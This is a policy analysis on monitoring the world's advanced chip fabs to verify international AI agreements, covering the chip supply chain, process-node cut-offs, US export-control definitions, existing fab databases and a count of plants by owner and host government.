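# Tracking the world's advanced chip factories: feasibility, China's role and the agreements needed

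## Chip fabs, process generations and the case for monitoring production

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that builds electronic circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon. A few dozen fabs at most can make the advanced logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data) that today's AI systems run on. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States own most of them. Several researchers have proposed that governments monitor these plants, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. States that agreed to limit or supervise AI development could then learn how many AI chips the plants make and who receives them. No international body does this yet. "Advanced fab" here means a fab that can make logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer.

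### From design to server

Nvidia designs the H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, but owns no fab, so it sends the finished design to TSMC. TSMC puts the pattern for each layer of the circuit onto a mask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. Machines coat a blank wafer with light-sensitive material, project the pattern of one layer onto it, etch away or add material according to the pattern, then repeat the process for the next layer. The sequence can take more than 1,000 steps and, for some circuits, use as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A wafer typically spends about three months in the fab. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month.

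A finished wafer carries around sixty copies of the H100 circuit, each called a die. The share of dies that work is the yield, which can be low when a manufacturing process is new. The wafer usually leaves the fab for another building, where saws cut it into separate dies.

To work as an AI chip, a logic die needs very fast memory close by. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory in their own fabs, stacking thin memory dies to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a step called advanced packaging, a plant mounts the logic die and several HBM stacks side by side on a common base and wires them to each other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, estimates that TSMC also does roughly 90 percent of this packaging. After the chip is tested, a manufacturer fits it to a board, installs the board in a server and mounts the server in a rack for a data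 centre.

Fabs handle two stages of the chain, processing logic wafers and processing memory wafers. The later stages happen in packaging and assembly plants, often under other owners and in other countries. Monitors could therefore count AI chips at several points, and a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests watching HBM, logic dies and packaging together.

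### Process generations and the light that prints them

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, with a length such as 14 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The number once roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. It stopped doing so around the turn of the century, but firms kept shrinking it because customers had learned to see a smaller number as progress. On a "3 nm" chip, neighbouring gates are about 50 nm apart. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", arguing that it was comparable to what its rivals sold as 7 nm. Within one company, however, a smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area and less power for the same calculation, which is why AI chip designers pay for newer generations.

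The wavelength of a fab's light largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. The most capable deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. With water between the lens and the wafer, and other optical techniques, a single exposure can print lines about 40 nm wide. To print finer lines, the fab has to split one layer's pattern over two, three or four exposures and align them almost perfectly. This takes longer, costs more and increases the risk of defects in every wafer, but TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way.

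Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print in one pass patterns that need several passes with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but they are far harder to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam must travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. A laser generates the light by turning droplets of tin into plasma. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. A monitor who followed these machines alone would see the newest fabs but miss any plant that reached 14 nm or 7 nm with DUV.

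### Why a fab is slow and expensive to build

*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, puts the cost of a fab at about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $3 billion in 2007. It also cites a 2017 estimate by the chief executive of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries that a plant would cost $10–12 billion if it could make 7 nm chips and $14–18 billion at 5 nm. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that recent leading fabs cost tens of billions of dollars.

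Machines account for most of the cost of a fab. The building also needs enormous clean rooms, miles of piping for ultrapure water and, in one case that Gwern found, 55–65 megawatts of power. Intel expected Fab 42 in Arizona to take about 10.5 million hours of construction labour. The owner then has to install the machines, tune them to each other and raise the yield until production is profitable. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan.

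Building an advanced fab is difficult even for a country with enough money, because the machines are useless on their own. A fab needs complete production lines that its engineers have tested as a whole, along with spare parts, service staff from the suppliers and constant adjustment. These requirements help a monitoring body, because new advanced fabs appear slowly and a country that wants one has to buy from a few suppliers over several years.

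### From slowing chips to counting them

Gwern collected the cost figures to ask whether anyone could slow the progress of computing. The essay looks ahead from 2012 and starts from a worry about whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulation would need vastly more computing power than existed then, and that would depend on ever better fabs. Because fabs were few, expensive and open to government control, "global regulation of chip fabs" could delay emulation. Gwern examines only whether this could work and expressly does not argue that anyone should do it, pointing out that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

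The most likely objection is that regulation would push the industry into many small plants. Gwern replies that the industry is concentrated because of economies of scale, so dispersing it would raise prices and slow progress, which is what the regulator wanted. The essay rules out small groups as regulators and suggests a powerful state or a coalition of states. At the time, every leading fab was in the United States or on an ally's territory. China was going to be the exception, and Gwern thought it very unlikely to consent to regulation because its government depended on economic growth, its large companies could defend themselves, and it distrusted international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. The essay allows that many of these attitudes might change before 2040. Berglas had earlier proposed a moratorium on faster computers, citing controls on nuclear fuel as a precedent,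 but he later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring fabs so that governments could check each other's compliance with rules on training large AI models, rather than to control the pace of chip progress. In his design, each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the chip's owner keeps records of every training run. Inspectors then pick chips at random and check whether their snapshots match the records.

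Random sampling works only if the inspectors know the whole population. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips and keeps another 5,000 in a warehouse. Sampling the declared chips would reveal nothing about the others. Shavit's plan therefore requires a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. An international consortium of governments, with a role like the IAEA's, would count chips at the production lines of every high-end fab, of which he found fewer than two dozen in 2023. A chain of custody would then follow each wafer, then each die, then each chip, so that the last recorded holder would be accountable for anything that went missing. On delivery, the directory would record the chip's unique number and its owner, who would have to report any resale or damage.

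The consortium would also check at the fab that new chips contain the security features on which the snapshots depend. Shavit would exempt data-centre chips bought by private individuals, provided their number stays small. He says the whole arrangement requires other countries to be able to notice when somebody builds a new fab, for instance by tracking sales of lithography equipment.

Shavit wrote that counting chips at the fabs might be "relatively straightforward." He worried more about the steps that follow, because the plants that cut and package wafers are less concentrated than fabs. That is still true for ordinary chips, but advanced packaging for AI chips with HBM is concentrated at TSMC, which makes the problem less of a concern for those chips. Shavit's proposal is an outline with open problems, and nobody has tested the chain of custody at the scale he has in mind.

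### Chips or data centres

Instead of monitoring factories, a government could look for the places where AI chips run, since large data centres are easy to spot. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track the chips.

Scher and Thiergart's main reason is that a violator does not need a large data centre. Developers are learning to train one model across distant sites, so a run that needs 100,000 H100s could use twenty sites with 5,000 each. They suppose this might cost 30 percent more, which a state could afford. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have capacity above 10 megawatts, so a small AI site would not stand out, and the same work needs less power each year as chips improve.

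Later evidence mostly supports them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how detection gets harder as sites shrink. At about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts, the cooling equipment identifies a data centre on satellite images. At 1,000, it looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

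Scher and Thiergart add that a search for data centres would turn up many that are not used for AI. By the estimate they cite, more than 80 percent of data-centre power in 2024 went to other work, and some of the sites run classified government networks that no state would readily open. The AI share has surely grown since, which weakens this argument. Their remaining argument is that the supply chain is narrow. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that fabs also offer a point of control earlier in AI development than data centres do.

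One drawback of monitoring chips is that they are small and valuable, and people smuggle them. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, cites an estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls. Those controls include nothing like Shavit's chain of custody, so the smuggling does not show that his system would fail, but it does show that people would have a strong incentive to break it. Scher and Thiergart recommend both kinds of monitoring and consider chip monitoring the more reliable between rival states.

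### The chips already sold

Monitoring fabs covers only new chips. Shavit conceded in 2023 that buyers already held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might never locate some of them. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, have since reported 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to named corporate owners. They place 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million or so in China and attribute 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere.

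The 20 million figure is probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI usually counts in this unit, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. It credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which again gives 20 million. The difference matters to anyone counting physical chips, because one chip can equal several H100s or only a fraction of one. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, which Somala and You of Epoch AI rate at 2 million H100-equivalents.

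The 20 million figure is for the end of 2025 and is already out of date. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), also for Epoch AI, finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the stock would have passed 30 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, though this is a rough extrapolation rather than a published count.

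It is hard to say how much of the stock cannot be traced. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified facilities that house only 15 percent of the total, though its project looked only for large sites. Estimates for China vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent from Western clouds, compared with the 1.12 million above.

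An agreement would have to deal separately with chips made before monitoring began, mainly by requiring owners to declare them when it took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for undeclared chips would then be limited to a fixed stock, as long as production monitoring worked. Rapid growth would also make the older chips less important. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips from monitored fabs would supply about three-fifths of it within a year of the start of monitoring. An agreement that capped or halted production would lose that advantage, and the older chips would remain important until they wore out.

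## Choosing which process generations to cover

Before a monitoring body can list any fabs, its member states have to agree on the oldest process generation to cover. This choice determines how many plants inspectors visit and how many governments have to let them in. If the body covers only the newest chips, TSMC, Samsung and Intel own almost every plant on the list. Including older generations adds fabs that mainly serve carmakers and appliance firms, in countries that may see little reason to accept inspectors for the sake of AI.

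### Four possible cut-offs

The table runs from the narrowest cut-off to the widest. Each also catches whatever the rows above it catch.

| Cut-off | AI chips it catches | What it misses | Monitoring it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made with EUV | Nvidia's H100 and its successors | Nvidia's A100 of 2020; China's 7 nm chips | The newest fabs of three large firms and very few others |
| 7 nm and newer | The A100; China's 7 nm chips | Nvidia's V100 of 2017 | DUV fabs at 7 nm, with China as a host |
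| 16/14 nm and newer | The V100 | Older chips with flat transistors, such as Google's first AI chip | Older plants of the large firms and more of the smaller producers |
| 28 nm and newer | Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015 | Little that is useful for large-scale AI today | Many plants that make ordinary chips, in several more countries |

Covering only fabs that use EUV machines is the easiest rule to apply, because ASML knows where it delivered each machine. But this rule would have left out the A100, which was made with DUV and was Nvidia's best chip until the H100 replaced it. China would also have no fabs to declare, because its most advanced ones rely on DUV.

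Moving the cutoff to 7 nm corrects both faults but makes coverage depend on what manufacturers call their processes. Intel's 10 nm plants would have become covered when Intel renamed the process "Intel 7". Samsung sells an 8 nm process that would just miss the cutoff.

OECD's *The chip landscape* compares commercial databases and shows that they don't reliably identify which plant makes what. Samsung advertises a 14 nm process on its website, but World Fab Watch, a database from the industry association SEMI, lists only 3, 8, 9, 11 and 28 nm for Samsung's logic processes. The database also gives only one feature size per fab, usually the finest, which exaggerates advanced capacity. The OECD considers the Chinese data especially unreliable and thinks actual capacity there is probably higher than its estimate. Any count of the plants each cut-off would add is therefore rough, and the monitoring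 body would need declarations from the owners, backed by physical checks.

At the other end, a 28 nm cut-off would include chips that US law already treats as a separate, older class. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has a rule on chip-plant subsidies that sets apart flat-transistor logic chips of the 28 nm generation or older. With that cut-off, inspectors would spend most of their time in plants that have nothing to do with AI.

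### The American definition of an advanced chip

The United States has had to draw a similar line for its export controls. The current version is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, a glossary of terms from the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls. As of August 2026, an "advanced-node" chip is one that meets any of these criteria:

- **Logic:** the chip has non-planar transistors, or its maker produced it at the 16/14 nm node or below.
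- **NAND flash**, the memory that stores data when the power is off: the chip has 128 layers or more.
- **DRAM**, the working memory from which manufacturers build HBM: the memory cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, the density exceeds 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or the die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. These vias are vertical connections through the silicon, which manufacturers use to wire stacked dies together.

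A planar transistor lies flat on the silicon, with the gate on top of the channel that carries the current. Flat designs stopped working well as transistors shrank, so chipmakers raised the channel into a thin fin and wrapped the gate around it. Intel adopted this design, the FinFET, at 22 nm and other firms did so at 16/14 nm, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023). Samsung has since moved to another non-planar design, starting at 3 nm, in which the gate surrounds the channel completely.

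After the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first controls in October 2022, a commenter objected that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, and the Bureau agreed. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tied the term to a figure in the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap, which fixes what "16/14" refers to regardless of how companies market their processes.

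The transistor's shape is a stronger test, because a laboratory can cut through a chip and see the shape under an electron microscope. If a firm relabelled its 14 nm process "20 nm", its transistors would still have fins. Intel's 22 nm chips also have fins, so they count as advanced although their label suggests otherwise. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that switching from flat transistors to fins also requires substantial changes in design and manufacturing, so a fab is unlikely to make the switch through gradual improvement.

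The Bureau had more trouble with memory. In 2022 it set a limit of "18 nm half-pitch" for DRAM, half-pitch being half the distance between repeated features. In December 2024 it replaced this with the cell size and density that the industry roadmap gave for such a chip, 0.0019 square micrometres and 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Six weeks later it changed those numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the roadmap's values came from a theoretical model, and that real DRAM of this class had larger cells and so fell outside the limit. Treaty drafters should therefore take their limits from measurements of actual chips, and they need a quick way to amend them.

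The American definition is a good starting point for an agreement because chipmakers and their suppliers already have to sort production by it, and most of its criteria are physical. But it is one country's rule, written to hold back China, and Chinese negotiators may resist adopting it. They could accept the transistor test and the memory measurements without accepting the policy behind them. The agreement could also drop the NAND limit, since counting AI chips doesn't require counting storage chips. The Bureau included that limit partly because advanced weapons need fast, dense data storage.

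### What it costs to use older processes

A cut-off works only if the chips it leaves out are poor substitutes for the ones it covers. Nvidia's published specifications give a rough idea of the performance gap. The table uses peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS). It excludes the optional shortcut of skipping zeros, which doubles the H100's advertised figure.

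| Chip | Process | Peak speed | Power | Chips needed to match one H100 | Their power compared with one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 125 TFLOPS | 300 W | 7.9 | 3.4 times |
| A100 | 7 nm | 312 TFLOPS | 400 W | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| H100 | 4 nm | 989 TFLOPS | 700 W | 1 | 1 |

Nvidia's V100 is made on TSMC's 12 nm process, a refinement of its 16 nm process, so a 16/14 nm cut-off covers the chip but a 7 nm cut-off does not.

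In practice, eight V100s would do less than one H100, because they lose time waiting to exchange data that would stay within a single chip. The H100 can also do 8-bit arithmetic, which the V100's AI circuits don't support, at twice its 16-bit speed. For work that tolerates such low precision, it would take closer to sixteen V100s to match one H100.

But the V100 is also an old design, so the fab doesn't explain the whole gap. The two dies are almost the same size, and the H100 has about 80 billion transistors to the V100's 21 billion. That is 3.8 times as many, yet the H100 is nearly eight times as fast. The rest of the speedup came from better use of the transistors and from faster clocks. Someone designing the best possible 12 nm AI chip today could probably beat the V100 by a good margin, perhaps matching an H100 with four or five dies instead of eight.

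Other estimates also give design a large role, but they differ on how large. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate by Nvidia that, over a decade, shrinking transistors made its chips 2.5 times faster at running AI models, while design changes made them 400 times faster. Most of the 400-fold gain comes from using lower-precision numbers. They also cite an unpublished estimate by Ruschhaupt, which they call highly uncertain. It excludes the change in precision and puts the gains at 4.9 times from shrinking transistors and 7.2 times from design. Both estimates point to a problem for a monitoring body, because designers can apply the same knowledge to chips made on an older process, and a cut-off based on process generation would not prevent this.

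### When older chips would be enough

A government that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but whose only unmonitored fab was a 12 nm one, would need about 800,000 V100s. These would draw about 240 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $150 million a year, before cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would have cost around $3 billion. A state with that budget could afford the extra electricity, and the cost would be minor for one with cheap hydroelectricity or coal.

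The fab could also make enough chips. At about sixty dies per wafer, 800,000 V100s would take about 13,000 wafers before allowing for defects. A plant with a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month could start that many in about six weeks, or enough in three months if half the dies failed. It would be harder to find enough memory, wire so many chips together and hide a site that draws three times the power.

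A manufacturer could shorten the wiring between older dies by putting several in one package, side by side or stacked. The package would behave more like one large modern chip, but each die would still use as much energy per calculation as before, and a stack would be harder to cool. The technique also depends on advanced packaging, so a monitor could detect it at that step.

Whether older chips would be useful to a violator depends on how much computing the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in existing proposals and found that the strictest bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while two others set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>. At 30 percent of peak speed, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days would take about 3.1 million V100s and more than 900 megawatts for the chips alone, which would be very hard to hide. Under the same assumptions,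 a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about 3,100 V100s and just under one megawatt, and the dies would fit on about fifty wafers. With a limit that low, an agreement that covered only 7 nm and newer processes would leave a very large gap.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the lower of these limits. It would also require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That is about 130 V100s, or two or three wafers. The draft sets its limits so low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms and data keep raising what the same amount of computing can produce. For the same reason, it would restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware.

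Koopmanschap and Barten expect this trend to weaken the control of fabs in particular. They argue that a state could not secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex to hide. As the computing needed for a violation falls, a smaller and simpler fab will be enough, and at some point a state could build one covertly. The trend weakens the tracking of chips from known fabs much less, because inspectors follow each chip individually, however few a violation requires.

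Koopmanschap and Barten don't regard the weakening of fab controls as the most urgent problem. They argue that at any given threshold, a secret fab is bigger and easier to find than the secret data centre that would use its chips, so the search for data centres fails first. This seems right for secret fabs, but it is less reassuring about a fab that operates openly below the cut-off and could add untracked chips every month. The search for hidden data centres would then never become the one-time task they hope for.

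On this evidence, 16/14 nm is the best place to begin. It includes every chip in the Nvidia comparison and coincides with a visible change in the transistor. A 28 nm cut-off would multiply the inspections to cover much weaker chips. Google built its first AI chip at 28 nm, but that chip could only run finished models, not train them. If a few thousand flat-transistor chips became enough for a forbidden training run, the members would have to extend coverage to 28 nm, and it would be wise to agree in advance how they would make that decision.

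### Memory fabs and packaging plants

Logic fabs make only part of an AI chip, so the members also have to decide whether to cover the plants that make HBM and those that join it to the logic die.

There is a strong case for covering HBM, because only three firms make it at scale and a violator who falls back on older logic chips needs more of it. At four stacks each, the 800,000 V100s in the example above would need 3.2 million stacks, though of an older and smaller kind. The H100s, at five or six each, would need about half a million. A shortage of memory could stop such a project even if nobody monitored its 12 nm fab. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues in *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules* that American controls had concentrated on processors and left HBM underregulated until December 2024.

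However, HBM is made from DRAM, and DRAM fabs mostly supply phones, computers and ordinary servers. Covering these fabs in full would add large plants whose owners also have trade secrets to protect. The group of producers may grow too. *Fab Tracker Q226*, an investor document, lists a new fab in Wuhan where the Chinese memory maker YMTC plans to devote half the capacity to DRAM for HBM in 2027. A violator could also build chips with slower memory, at some loss of performance.

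Inspectors can avoid much of the extra work by monitoring only the DRAM wafers with many through-silicon vias and the lines that stack the dies. The American limit of 3,000 vias per die could serve as the threshold. It applies regardless of memory cell size, so it would also catch stacks built from older DRAM.

The American government has already debated whether to cover packaging, and has reached different answers for different purposes. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted assembly, testing and packaging from its restrictions on equipment for advanced fabs. A commenter had complained that the restrictions covered test equipment just because it was at the same site as an advanced fab. The Bureau agreed to leave out any step that does not change the technology level of the chip. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop somebody from making advanced dies.

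By January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security was trying to find out where finished AI chips went, and it needed the packaging firms to do that. A fab knows which process it used to make a die, but it may not know what the die is for. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and even with the file it can be hard to work out how fast the chip will be. A customer could order dies with slightly fewer transistors than the number that raises suspicion, then pay another firm to combine several into a powerful chip.

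The Bureau presumes that every logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. The chip's designer can rebut this presumption if the government has vetted the company or it meets the government's conditions. Otherwise, one of 24 approved packaging firms can attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, as can the fab if it does the packaging itself outside the restricted countries. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An earlier warning threshold of 50 billion was too high, because chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit.

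An international monitor would also need to know what the dies become, so it should cover packaging, but only the advanced kind that joins logic to HBM. Most other packaging plants never handle an AI chip. Grunewald and Phenicie cite a 2021 figure that 22 percent of the world's assembly, test and packaging plants were in China. If a monitored fab sends dies to an ordinary packaging plant, the plant could report how many it received and what it made from them, and inspectors would visit only if the numbers did not match.

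## Listing the fabs, their owners and their host governments

Once the members agree on a cut-off, the monitoring body needs a register of every plant that meets it. The register has to name each plant's operator and its host government, whose consent inspectors need. The body could start from the lists of fabs that the chip industry already keeps for its own purposes.

### The lists that already exist

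The fullest commercial list of fabs is *World Fab Watch*, a spreadsheet that the industry association SEMI updates every quarter. The edition for the third quarter of 2026 covers over 1,600 fabs, research lines and pilot lines. An entry can include the plant's address, owner, clean-room size, wafer size, monthly capacity, process, and building and machine costs. A monitoring body could buy a single copy at the non-member price of $4,350 and have a first draft of its register almost at once.

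SEMI compiles the entries from sources such as company filings, investor presentations and spending plans, and fills the gaps with estimates. The result is good enough for a supplier looking for customers, but not for a treaty body.

The OECD built its own production database from this spreadsheet, two products of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, and desk research. In September 2025 the database listed 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were producing, 53 under construction and 54 only planned. The sources date from different years, the oldest from 2023. The capacity figures are informed guesses, and the OECD sees no point in putting error margins on them. Its agreements with the data sellers prevent it from publishing figures for individual firms, so outsiders see only totals for each economy and cannot check which plants they include.

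Besides Samsung's 14 nm process, SEMI's data lack the 5, 10 and 20 nm processes that TechInsights lists for the company, according to the OECD. GlobalFoundries gives 12 nm as its finest process, but SEMI lists one at 9 nm. These conflicts are less serious for a register with a 16/14 nm cut-off, because both firms qualify under every version of the data and inspectors could determine which of Samsung's plants belong on it.

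Missing entries are a bigger worry. The OECD could not assign 375 producing fabs to any type of chip, so an advanced plant among them would not appear in its count of advanced fabs. Most are probably small or old, since a plant that costs billions of dollars attracts attention. A real omission is most likely in China. Data sellers have sometimes added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press reported them.

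Entries for future plants err in the other direction, by including fabs that may never be built. Pranay Kotasthane points out in his notes on the OECD figures that they still include an Indian fab planned by Vedanta, whose joint venture with Foxconn collapsed in 2023. The databases also once listed Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg as likely to be built, but Intel has since cancelled it.

The OECD's database also covers production only up to the finished wafer, so it leaves out packaging plants, although the OECD may add them later. TSMC alone runs 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. A body that wanted to follow dies into finished AI chips would have to list packaging plants itself.

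### From a commercial list to a register

Each owner could declare its plants, and the host government would confirm the declaration. The body would then compare it with SEMI's commercial data and the toolmakers' delivery records. Inspectors would visit any site on which these three sources disagreed.

Each plant needs a permanent number and map coordinates, because company names for fabs are unreliable. One Tom's Hardware article, for example, calls TSMC's Dresden plant both Fab 23 and Fab 24. The register should also record the owner and host government separately. According to the OECD, STMicroelectronics is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its headquarters in Switzerland and runs fabs in Singapore, France and Italy. Most databases call it Swiss or Italian, but inspecting its Singapore plant requires Singapore's consent, whatever the company's nationality.

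The members would have to decide when a plant enters the register. The OECD counts a fab as under construction while the owner installs the machines, and as producing from its first trial wafers. Registering the plant when construction starts would be better for monitoring, because inspectors could then record the machines as they arrive.

Existing plants change too. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm capacity in Tainan to 3 nm, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, so little would seem to change from outside. TSMC also built or converted about nine sections of its plants a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. At that pace, a register updated once a year would be badly out of date by the end of the year, so SEMI's quarterly schedule seems a reasonable minimum.

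### Recounting the two dozen

Shavit took his 2023 figure of fewer than two dozen fabs at 14 nm and below from a volunteer-edited online list that was not made for this purpose. The list has a row for TSMC's Fab 14 in Tainan and further rows for sections of the same plant, so counting rows gives a different total from counting plants.

TSMC builds its large plants in sections called phases, each with its own clean room and machines. Fab 18 in Tainan has eight phases, four for 5 nm and four for 3 nm. It could count as one fab, as eight, or as part of a single Tainan site that also includes Fab 14.

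The count below treats each plant its owner has numbered or named as one fab, however many phases it has. It covers commercial plants that have started production and can make logic chips at 16/14 nm or newer, and excludes research lines and memory fabs. The entries are based on public announcements, not inspections, and the number of Chinese fabs is a minimum.

| Firm | Site and fabs | Host government | Newest process | Status in late 2026 |
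|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Hsinchu: Fabs 12, 20 | Taiwan | 2 nm | Producing; Fab 20 still raising output |
| TSMC | Tainan: Fabs 14, 18 | Taiwan | 3 nm | Producing |
| TSMC | Taichung: Fab 15 | Taiwan | 7 nm | Producing; Fab 25 under construction for 1.4 nm |
| TSMC | Kaohsiung: Fab 22 | Taiwan | 2 nm | Producing; more phases starting |
| TSMC | Phoenix: Fab 21 | United States | 4 nm | Producing; 3 nm due in 2027 |
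| TSMC | Nanjing: Fab 16 | China | 16 nm | Producing |
| Samsung | Giheung and Hwaseong: S1, S3, V1 | South Korea | 2 nm | Producing |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek: S5 | South Korea | 4 nm | Producing |
| Samsung | Austin: S2 | United States | 14 nm class | Producing |
| Intel | Hillsboro: D1B, D1C, D1D, D1X | United States | 18A (1.8 nm class) | Developing processes and producing |
| Intel | Chandler: Fabs 12, 42, 52 | United States | 18A | Producing |
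| Intel | Leixlip: Fabs 24, 34 | Ireland | Intel 3 | Producing |
| Intel | Kiryat Gat: Fab 28 | Israel | Intel 7 | Producing |
| GlobalFoundries | Malta, New York: Fab 8 | United States | 12 nm | Producing |
| UMC | Tainan: Fab 12A | Taiwan | 14 nm | Producing, but mostly older chips |
| SMIC | Shanghai: SN1 | China | 7 nm | Producing; working towards 5 nm |

This gives 26 fabs at 16 sites, counting the neighbouring campuses at Giheung and Hwaseong as one site. TSMC, Samsung and Intel own 23 of the fabs. Five of the 26 started volume production after Shavit wrote: TSMC's Fabs 20, 21 and 22 and Intel's Fabs 34 and 52. The other 21 fit his figure of "fewer than two dozen", provided that each large TSMC plant counts as one fab.

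The OECD found 48 producing fabs that make logic chips below 20 nm. Much of the difference between that count and the total of 26 here comes from the counting rule. The OECD's fabs have an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents, which convert wafers of every size to the area of an 8-inch one. Advanced fabs use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the average is about 32,000 actual wafers. That is close to the size of one TSMC phase, since two or three phases of Fab 18 reportedly reached a combined 60,000 wafers a month in 2023. Counting TSMC's plants by phase would raise the total from 26 to around 40, and further Chinese plants may account for some of the rest.

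Inspectors need to count both sites and phases. The host government gives permission to enter a site, so the number of sites determines how many access arrangements the body has to negotiate. Inspectors have to count wafers phase by phase because each phase has its own machines and can run a different process.

Either way, there are few advanced plants. The OECD counts 48 fabs that can make logic chips newer than 20 nm, compared with 244 that can make them at 20 nm or older. Most of the older group also make other kinds of chip, such as power or analog chips. Of the 48 advanced fabs, 96 percent make only advanced logic, so an inspector in one of them would seldom have to separate advanced logic wafers from other kinds.

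### Plants still being built

Several more sites could enter the register over the next few years, and two of the governments involved host nothing on the list above.

| Firm | Site | Host government | Planned process | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and partners | Dresden | Germany | 12 nm | Under construction |
| TSMC and partners | Kumamoto, second phase | Japan | 3 nm | Construction stalled |
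| Rapidus | Chitose, Hokkaido | Japan | 2 nm | Making prototypes |
| Samsung | Taylor, Texas | United States | 2 nm | Being built and equipped |
| Intel | Ohio | United States | Not settled | Delayed |

Germany would have nothing to declare under a 7 nm cut-off but would become a host government under a 16/14 nm one, because part of the Dresden plant's capacity will use TSMC's 16 and 12 nm processes. The plant will serve carmakers and industrial firms and will probably never make an AI chip for a data centre.

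Japan may already host an advanced fab. TSMC announced that the first phase of its Kumamoto plant would make 16 and 12 nm chips as well as older ones, but Tom's Hardware reports production only at 28 and 22 nm. If the machines for the finer processes are in place, the plant already belongs in the register. A visit could establish whether they are, which a database entry could not.

Companies also cancel planned fabs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Annual Global IC Fabs And Facilities Report* records that in 2025 Intel cancelled its projects in Germany and Poland and slowed construction of its Ohio plant again. A treaty that named the host governments would soon need amending. It would be simpler to require every member, including those with no such plants, to declare any plant that meets the definition.

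### Coverage as each host joins

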